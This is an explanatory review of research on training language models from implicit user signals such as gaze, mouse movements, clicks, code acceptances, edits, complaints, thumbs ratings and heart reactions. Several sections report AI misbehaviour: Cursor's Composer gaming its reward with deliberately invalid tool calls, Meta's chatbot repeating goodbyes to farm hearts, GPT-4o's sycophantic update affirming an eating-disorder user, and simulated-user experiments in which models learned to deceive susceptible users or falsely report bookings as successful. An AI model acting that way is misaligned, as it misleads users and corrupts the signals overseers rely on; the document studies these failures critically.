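The researchers tried to predict workers' choices on the 695 pairs. They tested each predictor with five-fold cross-validation, which meant dividing the pairs into five parts, training on four and testing on the fifth, and repeating this until they had tested on every part.

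Predicting the workers' choices from the text was hard because all the answers came from capable models and the workers were not experts on the topics. ModernBERT, a recent relative of BERT, was right 55.5% of the time when trained on the text, and larger models did no better. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not trained on these choices, was right 53% of the time.

For the behavioural signals, the researchers used a random forest, which combines the predictions of many small decision trees. Its inputs were the lengths of the question and answers, along with summaries of each recording, such as how far into each answer the worker got, how long the gaze or pointer stayed on each answer, and where the gaze or pointer was at different times. People tended to read further into the answer they preferred and to spend longer on it.

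With its 50 most useful features, the random forest was right 64.2% of the time. Accuracy fell to 62.7% without the gaze features and to 60.9% without the mouse features. The mouse data seemed more useful than the webcam data, although the gap between 64.2% and 62.7% is only about ten pairs out of 695. When the researchers trained separate forests for short, medium and long answers, the one for short answers relied much more on gaze.

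The random forest and the text-only ModernBERT differ in both the information they use and the type of model. ModernBERT reached only 59.0% when it received the behavioural features as well as the text. The paper doesn't report a random forest that used only text features such as answer length, so we can't tell how much of the random forest's advantage came from the behavioural data and how much from a method better suited to a small dataset.

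Some features may also reflect the act of rating. One set covers the whole recording, including the time workers spent filling in their ratings. Another excludes that time, but relies on an estimate of it from the data. In the image experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues, the best predictor of a choice was where the person looked last. In ordinary chatbot use nobody has to choose an answer, so any signal that comes from choosing would disappear.

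### Training eight small models

The researchers next tested whether better predictions lead to better language models. They first trained eight models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, including GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.2 3B and four Qwen models, to imitate all the collected answers. They then trained each model on the answer pairs with a form of DPO, using a reward model's predictions as the preference labels. Each prediction came from a reward model trained on the other parts of the data.

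GPT-4.1 mini then scored, from 1 to 10, each model's answers to 300 new prompts before and after DPO. The table shows the average gain for the eight models.

| Source of the preference labels | Accuracy in predicting workers' choices | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' stated choices | – | 0.11 |
| ModernBERT, text | 55.5% | 0.12 |
| ModernBERT, text and behaviour | 59.0% | 0.20 |
| Random forest without mouse | 60.9% | 0.11 |
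| Random forest without gaze | 62.7% | 0.35 |
| Random forest with mouse and gaze | 64.2% | 0.19 |

The mouse version raised the average score from about 4.84 to 5.19, a modest improvement but nearly three times the gain of the text version. Longer answers can't explain the improvement, since answers from these models were about 11% shorter than before DPO. The mouse version did better than the text version for six of the eight models, all except GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 3B.

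### Why the more accurate predictor gave a worse model

Adding gaze data made the predictions more accurate but nearly halved the gain from training on them. The researchers attribute this to the random forest overfitting to noise in the gaze data, which they say made the language models worse at writing long answers. The results by answer length fit this explanation.

| Length of answer | Gain with mouse | Gain with mouse and gaze |
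|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Medium | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Long | 0.43 | 0.23 |

Accuracy also doesn't measure how confident a predictor is, which mattered here. The researchers used rDPO, a variant designed for unreliable labels, which they say can emphasise pairs on which the reward model is very confident. Suppose, as a simplification, that a pair's influence is the distance of the predicted probability from one half. One predictor is right on six pairs out of ten, with a probability of 0.7 when right and 0.55 when wrong. Its correct labels have a total influence of 1.2 and its mistakes 0.2. Another is right on seven of the ten, with a probability of 0.6 when right and 0.75 when wrong. Its correct labels have a total influence of 0.7 and its mistakes 0.75, so its mistakes outweigh its correct labels even though it is more accurate than the first. Knowing how confident the random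 forests were when they were wrong would test this explanation, but the paper doesn't report it.

Another possible reason is that the workers and GPT-4.1 mini valued different things. Training on the workers' stated choices, which a perfect predictor would reproduce exactly, raised the score by only 0.11. Predicting the workers better therefore does not guarantee a higher score from this judge.

Finally, the difference may be partly due to chance. Using the mouse alone gave a larger gain for five of the eight language models, while the other three did slightly better with gaze included. Nearly three quarters of the total difference came from two models, OLMo 2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B. Repeating the training with different random seeds would show whether using the mouse alone still gives the larger gain overall.

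### Choosing features before cross-validation

The 64.2% accuracy is probably too high because of how the researchers chose the 50 features. They trained a random forest on all 695 pairs, kept the features it relied on most, and only then ran cross-validation, so the choices in each test part had already influenced which features the predictor could use.

If 1,000 features were all random numbers, some of them would happen to match people's choices in a small dataset. If a researcher picked those features using all the data, they would also match the choices in the test part, and the predictor would do better than chance without having learned anything. The correct procedure is to select the features again for each round of cross-validation, using only the four training parts.

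Without feature selection, the random forest's accuracy was 60.7%. Some of the extra 3.5 points with selection may be real, because removing useless features can help a predictor, but a real gain can't be separated from the bias using the published results. The safer estimate is 60.7%, which is still about five points, or about 36 pairs, above ModernBERT with text.

The versions without mouse or gaze started from the same 50 features, so their accuracies may be inflated too. Noisy gaze features that matched the choices by chance could also explain why the full version looked more accurate but gave worse results in training. The bias is less likely to explain the gain of 0.35, since it would pull the predicted labels towards the workers' stated choices, and training on those choices helped little.

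### Other weaknesses in the evidence

The paper describes cross-validation across pairs but does not mention keeping each worker's pairs together. The same people, and even different questions from the same conversation, may therefore appear in both training and test data. A predictor could learn how one very active worker behaves and do worse on new people. Giving the random forest the identities of the five most active workers as an input did not improve it. This is mildly reassuring, but reading habits can still identify a person indirectly. Papadopoulos and colleagues avoided the problem by testing on people who were absent from the training data. Testing IFLLM this way could lower its accuracy, but the result would matter most to a chatbot company, because most of its users would be new to the predictor.

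The comparison with workers' stated choices is also unfair. Those choices had no confidence measure, so the researchers used ordinary DPO for them and rDPO for all the predicted labels. The difference between 0.11 and 0.35 may come partly from the training method, so it doesn't show that watching people works better than asking them. A fairer test could use the 1-to-5 ratings that workers gave each answer, treating a larger difference between two ratings as a more confident choice. The comparison between text and mouse doesn't have this problem, since both used rDPO.

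The scores also depend on GPT-4.1 mini, and the check with human judges was small. Two workers compared answers from one language model, Llama 3.2 3B, for each of 30 prompts. Their ratings rose by 0.38 points after training with mouse and gaze but fell after training with text, by either 0.41 or 0.05 points depending on which of the paper's tables is correct. On the same prompts, GPT-4.1 mini's ratings rose by 0.47 after either kind of training.

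This check did not include the version trained with the mouse alone, so no human judgement supports the largest gain. It also used one of the two language models for which GPT-4.1 mini had rated the text version above the mouse version. A larger check on all eight models could confirm or reverse the ranking.

### A reader for every answer

Even if these results hold up, this reward model can score an answer only after a person has been recorded reading it. If reading an answer takes a minute, scoring one answer to each of the 31,144 prompts in InstructGPT's last training stage would require about 520 hours of reading, and training may need several answers per prompt.

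The researchers avoided this by using DPO on answers that workers had already read. That works for one round, but as Chang and colleagues acknowledge, each further round of RLHF would require showing people the new answers. A developer could instead use the behaviour to label pairs and train a text reward model on those labels. That model could score new answers without a reader, but it would have to predict from text alone the preferences inferred from mouse movements, and in IFLLM text predicted people's choices poorly. Predicting the behaviour from the text has the same limit.

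A company with millions of users already has people reading its chatbot's answers. It could easily record their mouse movements without a camera, though IFLLM warns that companies might do so without consent. But most chatbots show one answer at a time, and IFLLM gives weaker evidence for that case. With 248 examples and the same kind of feature selection, the random forest correctly predicted whether a worker preferred the current answer to the previous one 62.9% of the time. It explained only about 5% of the variation in workers' ratings of single answers. Many people also use chatbots on phones, which have no pointer. Scrolling might provide some of the same information, since it seems to be one reason the mouse was useful, but IFLLM did not test scrolling on its own.

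## Clicks, copies, edits and follow-up messages as feedback

Chatbot companies already record much of what people do with an answer. A service can log whether a user copies, edits or ignores it, or writes back to complain, without a camera or a rating form. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that only 1 to 3% of users are willing to give explicit feedback, so records of ordinary use are far more plentiful. To train on these records, a developer has to decide what each action means, and how to interpret a user doing nothing.

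### Clicks on search answers

The Chinese search engine Baidu shows an answer written by a language model above its search results. In *The Real, the Better*, Jiang, Yan and colleagues (2024) collected about 100,000 records from Baidu. Each record had a query, an answer and users' page views, clicks, likes and dislikes.

Many queries come up only once, so the team could rarely compare two answers to the same query. One of their methods trains a classifier to predict the level of each reaction from the query and the answer, then combines the four levels into a reward:

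$$r = \frac{\text{likes} - \text{dislikes}}{\text{views} + \text{clicks}}$$

If the levels are 3 for likes, 1 for dislikes, 5 for views and 3 for clicks, the reward is 2/8, or 0.25. Raising clicks to 5 lowers the reward to 0.2. The researchers describe clicks as a positive sign, but in this formula more clicks reduce the reward of an answer that people like.

The other method puts a description of users' reactions in the prompt, and the policy learns to write an answer that would get those reactions. A second language model classifies records as real or as containing newly written answers, and the policy earns a reward when a record with its answer is classified as real. After training, the developer always puts the most favourable reactions in the prompt.

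Baidu's annotators compared a 13-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary RLHF before and after further training by the second method. The further-trained model won 19% of comparisons, lost 6% and tied the rest. The classifier method did less well, and neither method showed a significant benefit when GPT-4 was the judge. The researchers did not test clicks separately from likes, so explicit feedback may account for the gain. They also don't report whether users clicked on or liked the new answers more often.

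### Accepted and rejected code suggestions

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in language models. One of them, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. It handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company turned these choices into a reward in 2025. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

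$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore gets the highest expected reward by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion.

This kind of training needs data from the current version of the model, so Cursor releases new versions throughout the day. Each round of release and data collection takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before but saw fewer unwanted ones. These figures don't show whether the accepted code was better.

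In March 2026, Cursor described similar training for Composer, its model for longer coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release an improved version as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The company doesn't give the number of users or the margin of error.

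Composer also learned to exploit the scoring rules. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so that it avoided a penalty. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real users are trying to get work done. But in both cases the reward did not reflect the problem, and staff had to change the rules.

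### Edits to a draft

An edit to a draft shows what the user would have preferred, which a click cannot do. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, used edits to adapt a model's writing to the user without changing the model's parameters. After a substantial edit, their program has GPT-4 describe a preference that would explain it, such as a wish for short bullet points. For a new document, the program looks up the descriptions from the most similar earlier documents and adds a summary of those descriptions to the prompt. Users can read the descriptions and correct them.

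The researchers measured effort by edit distance, the smallest number of tokens that a person must insert, delete or replace. Over 200 documents, the best versions of the method reduced total edit distance by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with no learning. For summaries, applying one general preference to every document did worse than learning nothing, because the user wanted a different style for each kind of document.

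That user was GPT-4, following hidden preferences the researchers had written. The researchers also ran a small check with three people, whose edits to the method's summaries totalled 211 tokens on average, compared with 98 for summaries written with the true preference in the prompt. But these people were applying a preference the researchers had given them. People editing their own emails also add facts the model couldn't have known, and a program could mistake such an addition for a style preference.

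### Complaints in later messages

WildChat is a collection of conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their logs. In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to search 148,715 of these conversations for signs of satisfaction, such as thanks, and of dissatisfaction, such as a request for a revision. GPT-4 found signs of dissatisfaction in 13,582 conversations and of satisfaction in 5,447.

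The answer that led to a complaint became the rejected answer in a preference pair. GPT-4 then summarised what the user wanted and wrote a new answer, which became the chosen one. This produced 20,281 pairs. Users never saw the chosen answers, so their complaints are evidence only about the rejected ones.

The researchers tested the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a GPT-4 model compares answers with those of a reference model. The length-corrected win rate of Phi 3, a small Microsoft model, rose from 24.3% to 34.9%. Most of this gain probably came from GPT-4's writing, because Phi 3 reached 32.5% when trained without complaints, on GPT-4's answers to UltraFeedback prompts. For Qwen 2, the version without complaints did slightly better (40.6% against 39.4%). Complaints helped Qwen 2 more when it wrote both answers in each pair itself (42.6% against 38.3%).

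DRIFT builds preference pairs from user complaints without using a stronger model. It starts with 491 conversations in which the user complained about an answer and was then satisfied with a revised one, so both answers in each pair reflect the user's reaction. In each later round, the model sees every complaint and writes a new answer to the prompt that led to it. DPO then trains the model to prefer the new answer to the original, though nothing checks that the new one is better.

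The table shows results for Qwen2.5 7B. WildBench scores models on difficult requests from real users. The last three rows show two rounds of training that followed the initial 491 pairs, and training for the final row used only about 4,000 examples.

| Training | WildBench | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7 | 37.7% | 39.7% |
| The 491 initial pairs | 49.1 | 42.7% | 42.1% |
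| DRIFT | 51.7 | 46.6% | 42.7% |
| Both answers written by the model | 46.2 | 35.8% | 37.1% |
| Praised answers as chosen, the model's own as rejected | 37.9 | 20.6% | 29.0% |

The 491 initial pairs account for most of DRIFT's length-corrected gain on AlpacaEval 2, but not for most of its gain on WildBench. Training the model towards praised answers did serious harm. Wang, Li and colleagues think a fixed set of praised answers becomes outdated as the model changes. Another possible reason is that the praised answers came from older ChatGPT models and were often worse than Qwen's own.

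It is also unclear how much DRIFT depends on feedback from users. The researchers repeated the experiment with rejected answers from UltraFeedback, where the ratings come from GPT-4. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 then improved from 55.1 to 59.3 on WildBench, compared with 58.3 when they used users' complaints. DRIFT may only need a worse answer to train the model away from. Olmo 3's developers similarly paired a large model's answers with those of a small one.

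### How reliable follow-up messages are

Feedback in later messages is hard to detect. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* labelled 109 conversations by hand and then used GPT-4o mini to find the messages that contained feedback. The model found only 36% of them, and 39% of the messages it flagged were not feedback. Shi and colleagues used the larger GPT-4o to identify satisfaction and dissatisfaction. Its agreement with human annotators was 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This was similar to the agreement between humans.

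Praise can be a misleading signal even when a model detects it correctly. In conversations from Arena, the prompts that led to praise were of lower average quality than randomly chosen ones. Many came from users who were trying to get the model to break its safety rules and praised it for complying. A model trained to repeat praised answers would learn to comply with such requests.

The researchers then tested whether complaints could improve two older 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral. GPT-4o mini wrote new answers to 20,000 prompts for each version of the training data, and the models learned to imitate them. The table shows the results for WildChat prompts. MT-Bench has 80 short, hand-written questions, each with a follow-up.

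| New answers used for training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| To random prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| To prompts that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| To the same prompts, with the complaint visible | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Showing GPT-4o mini the user's complaint gave the best results on MT-Bench but the worst of the three on WildBench, where Vicuna ended up below its original score. For example, a user might ask for a plot and then complain that the y-axis has no label. The new answer includes the label, but in training it is paired with the original request, which didn't ask for one. The researchers suggest that a model trained this way learns to guess at unstated wishes and follows clear instructions less closely.

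On WildBench, random prompts worked better than prompts that had led to complaints, so complaints didn't help find the model's weak points. A simpler method, which made praised answers more likely and criticised ones less likely, lowered Vicuna's WildBench score to 24.3.

### Silence is not disapproval

Most answers get no recorded reaction. In an open-source version of Cursor's method, described in RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, the software records a rejection if the programmer doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds, so a programmer who takes 11 seconds to check a long suggestion counts as rejecting it. By contrast, the method of Gao, Taymanov and colleagues counts an unedited draft as a success, even if the user threw it away.

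Users also give less feedback on some kinds of answer than on others. Suppose a chatbot gives 500 answers in code and 500 in prose, all equally good, and users copy 20% of the code answers but 2% of the prose answers. The log would contain 100 copies of code and 10 of prose, and a reward model trained on these counts would favour code ten to one.

Inverse propensity weighting corrects this by dividing each copy by the probability that a user copies a good answer of that kind. Each copy of code then counts as 1/0.2 = 5 answers, and each copy of prose as 1/0.02 = 50. This gives the correct totals of 100 × 5 = 500 for code and 10 × 50 = 500 for prose. The estimate for prose is much noisier, because three extra copies, which could easily occur by chance, would raise it by 150 but would raise the estimate for code by only 15.

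The probability that a user will copy a good answer is hard to know. If users copied 10 out of 500 prose answers, all 500 may have been good and users copied 2% of them, or only 50 may have been good and users copied 20% of those. The log would be the same in both cases. To tell them apart, the developer would need to know which answers were good, which is what the reward model is supposed to learn. The probability also varies with the user and the device, since copying is less convenient on a phone. A developer could ask a random sample of users what they thought of an answer, but that means collecting explicit feedback again.

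### ImplicitRM

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes ImplicitRM, which jointly estimates an answer's quality and the user's tendency to copy. It assumes that a user copies an answer only if they like it and are in the habit of copying that kind of answer. Answers therefore fall into four groups, depending on whether the user likes the answer and whether they habitually copy that kind. A copied answer always belongs to the group where both are true, while an uncopied answer could belong to any of the other three.

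One small network estimates the probability *p* that the user likes the answer, and another estimates the probability *q* that the user is active. Apart from a small constant for stability, the probability that the user liked an uncopied answer is

$$P(\text{liked} \mid \text{not copied}) = \frac{p(1-q)}{1-pq}$$

Suppose *p* is 0.6. If *q* is 0.9, the formula gives 0.06/0.46, or 0.13, so silence is strong evidence against the answer. If *q* is 0.02, it gives 0.595, so silence is almost no evidence either way. ImplicitRM uses these probabilities as partial labels, so in the second case the uncopied answer counts as 59.5% good and 40.5% bad. It then updates both networks and recalculates the probabilities.

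The researchers tested the method on three datasets with known ratings. They hid most of the ratings and simulated which answers users would copy. The table shows how much of the variation in the true labels each method explained, where 1 is perfect.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every uncopied answer as bad | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
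| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Weighting alone barely helped, because in this test it still counted every uncopied answer as bad. The best earlier methods that allow for good but uncopied answers scored 0.28, 0.48 and 0.75. Most of the improvement therefore came from no longer assuming that uncopied answers are bad, not from estimating how the tendency to copy varies.

The simulation is also easier than real use because the chance of a copy depended on how good the answer was, not on whether it was code or prose, so it didn't reproduce the bias in the example above. Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that their training objective is unbiased, but only if the estimated group probabilities are correct. Copy logs alone can't guarantee this, because the chance of a copy is *p* times *q*. A *p* of 0.6 with a *q* of 0.2 gives the same chance of a copy as a *p* of 0.2 with a *q* of 0.6.

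ImplicitRM also treats every copy as a sign of approval, though people may copy a wrong answer to show it to a colleague. This assumption matters most for safety, which is what the researchers measured when they used the method to train a policy. A Qwen2.5 policy trained with ImplicitRM responded safely to 93% of the harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark, compared with 84% when the reward model had counted uncopied answers as bad. But the simulated users in this test copied safe answers, whereas a real user who asks for harmful instructions is more likely to copy the instructions than a refusal.

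## Thumbs-up ratings and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

A thumbs-up is easier to interpret than a copied answer, because the user means it as a judgement. In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward based on these ratings to the training of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The updated model flattered users and encouraged harmful ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company published two accounts of what happened, making this the best-documented failure of a user signal in a widely used chatbot.

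### What changed in training

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updated GPT-4o. For each update, staff tested many small training changes separately, then combined them in one model. The last stage was reinforcement learning with several reward signals, which covered whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, whether users liked it, and whether it followed the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour.

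OpenAI meant the April update to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and newer data. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI has not said how much weight this reward had.

The weight given to thumbs ratings can change which answer gets the higher total reward. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.7, while the thumbs reward gives them 0.2 and 0.8. If thumbs ratings count for 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.84 to 0.72. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.68. Two changes that each moved 20 percentage points of the weight to thumbs ratings could therefore pass separate tests but fail when combined.

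### Why OpenAI released it

Results from OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. In a live trial, the small number of users who received the new model seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who chat with each model before release, thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions alone justified holding back the update. It released the update because users in the trial had responded well.

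The trial was a poor check on the new reward because users' approval, measured by thumbs ratings, was part of both the training signal and the test. Casper and colleagues illustrate this problem with the robotic hand.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it had concluded from user feedback and other signals that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report of one harmful exchange. A user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them.

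### What OpenAI knows and what it suspects

OpenAI states the sequence of events, the added reward and the lack of sycophancy tests as facts. It is less certain about the cause, and its two posts differ on it. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, states without qualification that the model became overly supportive because the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

In the longer post, a few days later, OpenAI is more cautious and calls its explanation an "early assessment" in which each change "may have played a part". It believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. Memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but OpenAI had no evidence that it generally did.

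Neither post reports a version trained without the thumbs reward, which would show how much that reward contributed to the sycophancy. The incident is strong evidence that users' approval failed to reveal the sycophancy before release, but without that comparison it is weaker evidence that training on their ratings caused it.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to give more weight to testers' impressions. It also promised to block a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if live trials looked good. OpenAI did not promise to stop training on ratings, but it said in the first post that it would revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

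### Meta's love reactions

Meta has published some of the measurements missing from OpenAI's account. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of one model with different weights on the "love" reaction and compared them in live use. This reaction is a heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can add to an answer. The researchers call it an implicit signal, though it is explicit feedback, like a thumbs-up.

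They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to keep using the chatbot. A ten-percentage-point difference in the share of answers someone gave a heart on their first day was associated with 8% higher odds that they were still active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up ratings was associated with 5% higher odds.

The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a user would give an answer a heart. A tenth of these answers had one, and the rest counted as negative examples, although most of those users had probably just not reacted. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts during live trials.

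They then trained versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on three rewards, weighting helpfulness at 0.7, safety at 0.3 and hearts by an amount that varied between versions. Each version answered at least a million user prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
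| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Safety scores also fell in both versions trained on hearts. The gains in hearts are small in absolute terms. Only about 0.1% of answers got a heart to begin with, so a 28% rise means roughly 280 more hearts per million answers. The smaller gain is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 19%. That range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent when the same user may have sent many of them.

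The "bye" column shows reward hacking. People often add a heart as they end a conversation, so in the training data, answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing nonsense. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

If the extra goodbyes got hearts at the same doubled rate, they would explain only about 2 of the 28 percentage points. Most of the gain probably came from a more cheerful tone, which Han and colleagues describe as the most visible change. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

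The live trial did not measure sycophancy, and a cheerful tone isn't necessarily sycophantic. But *Pander Score* (2026) cites a *Nature* paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) which found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

### Learning which users to mislead

An average rating can also hide harm to a few people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using language models to simulate users and rate answers. They started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, which already had safety training, and repeatedly collected ratings of its answers and trained it on them. They used KTO, a training method that needs only single answers marked good or bad, not preference pairs.

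| Situation | What led to good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-style chat wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Support for the plan | To encourage it |
| A booking tool fails, which the user cannot see | Not hearing about the error | To claim that the booking had succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The user tries it and has a good experience | To leave out the risks |
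| A user asks a politically loaded question | Agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

Every user in these tests rewarded the bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for the therapy-style chats, so the researchers repeated the therapy-style experiment with only 2% of users rewarding harmful encouragement. Background notes in the prompt described these users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The model learned to encourage harmful plans when talking to the gullible or overdependent users, but still gave the others appropriate advice. This happened even when the notes did not say outright that a user was gullible.

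An example shows why training leads to this behaviour. Suppose 98 of 100 users give +1 for honest advice and −1 for harmful encouragement, and the other two do the reverse. Honest advice for everyone scores 96, and encouragement for everyone scores −96. A model that can tell the two groups apart scores 100 by giving each what it rates highly. The gain from 96 to 100 would be easy to miss in an average, but it rewards the model for misleading those two people.

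The safeguards had mixed results. Adding safety data did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up as much as three quarters of the training data. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests, which could make a harmful model look safe. Another safeguard used GPT-4o mini to remove conversations with harmful answers before training. This often helped, and in the booking task it stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. But the model learned to discourage people from booking instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather.

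Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change even when every simulated user had rewarded harmful behaviour. In the 2% experiment the difference disappeared. General tests rarely include the cues the model uses to identify a susceptible person.

The experiment's main weakness is that its users were simulated and the researchers decided what they would reward. The researchers concede that the feedback in the risky-advice task was unrealistic. The experiment shows what a model can learn if some users give such ratings, but it doesn't measure how many real users do. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority is enough. They also think that paid raters are harder to exploit in this way, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer, whereas users reveal a good deal about themselves in their messages.

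### Few ratings, given in the moment

When users send hearts on 0.1% of answers, a million answers yield about 1,000 hearts. At Meta, hearts were concentrated in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing. They provide much less evidence about subjects where people rarely send them, even for useful answers.

People also rate an answer before they know its consequences. Someone who asks whether to confront their boss can tell at once whether the reply was encouraging, but may need weeks to find out whether it was good advice.

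Waiting longer before measuring satisfaction may not solve this. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* ("What is AI sycophancy?"; Lee, 2026) describes experiments with 2,405 people that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026. After a single conversation with a sycophantic AI, people were more convinced that they were right in a dispute and less willing to apologise or make up with the other person. They also trusted the AI more and were keener to use it again. A developer who rewarded return visits would therefore risk rewarding flattery. The link between hearts and continued use at Meta has the same problem, since people may return to a chatbot because it flatters them.

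### Faults that only users notice

There is still a good case for collecting ratings. Han and colleagues point out that paid annotators follow guidelines written by researchers and may not share the priorities of the people who use the chatbot. Users also know things that a paid rater would have to guess, such as what they meant by an ambiguous request, whether the code ran on their computer and whether a draft email sounds like them. OpenAI still considers thumbs ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. User feedback also helped alert the company to the faulty update after its release.

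Ratings work best for faults that users can recognise at the time and have no reason to welcome, such as a program that crashes. They work less well for a flattering review of a bad business plan, because users can't recognise the fault at the time and have reason to welcome the praise. Users must also be able to tell a bad answer from a good one that disappoints them. In the booking experiment, an honest report of an error tended to get a negative rating. Meta's reward model also gave low scores to some justified refusals, and filtering the training data hardly helped.

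Misleading ratings do more harm when they are used directly as the reward, because the model learns from every one. If staff instead read a sample of low-rated answers and write a test for each fault they find, a misleading rating only wastes a few minutes of their time. As a compromise, Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when a separate model also scores the answer as helpful, though they have not tried this. In the GPT-4o update, the separate model would have needed to detect sycophancy, which OpenAI's release tests did not measure.

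### Sycophancy in newer models

When training its next major model, GPT-5, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as part of the reward, according to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of messages, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's faster main model. In early live trials, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The card does not say whether the scoring method in these tests was independent of the one used in training. If it was not, the model may have learned to avoid only the kinds of flattery that this method detects.

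OpenAI continued to use user signals. It trained GPT-5's router, which decides which version of the model answers, on data such as when users switch models and which answers they prefer. It also consulted outside experts on questions that users may be badly placed to judge. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, more than 170 mental health experts helped with an update in October 2025, and the company added a test for emotional reliance on the chatbot.

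Developers can also overcorrect for sycophancy. Anthropic reports much less sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 than in Sonnet 4.6, but not the same progress on overly discouraging "wet blanket" responses.

Independent tests from 2026 show that sycophancy remains common under pressure. In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a language model played a user who argued for a false claim or a stereotype for up to 25 turns, never backing down and adapting each message to the previous reply. The table shows how often four commercial models ended up endorsing the user's position.

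| Model | False claim, within 5 turns | False claim, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

For false claims, the figures include the 2 to 8% of cases in which the model didn't give the correct answer at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, so its own results may be biased. Few real users would argue for 25 turns, so the five-turn figures are more relevant to ordinary use.

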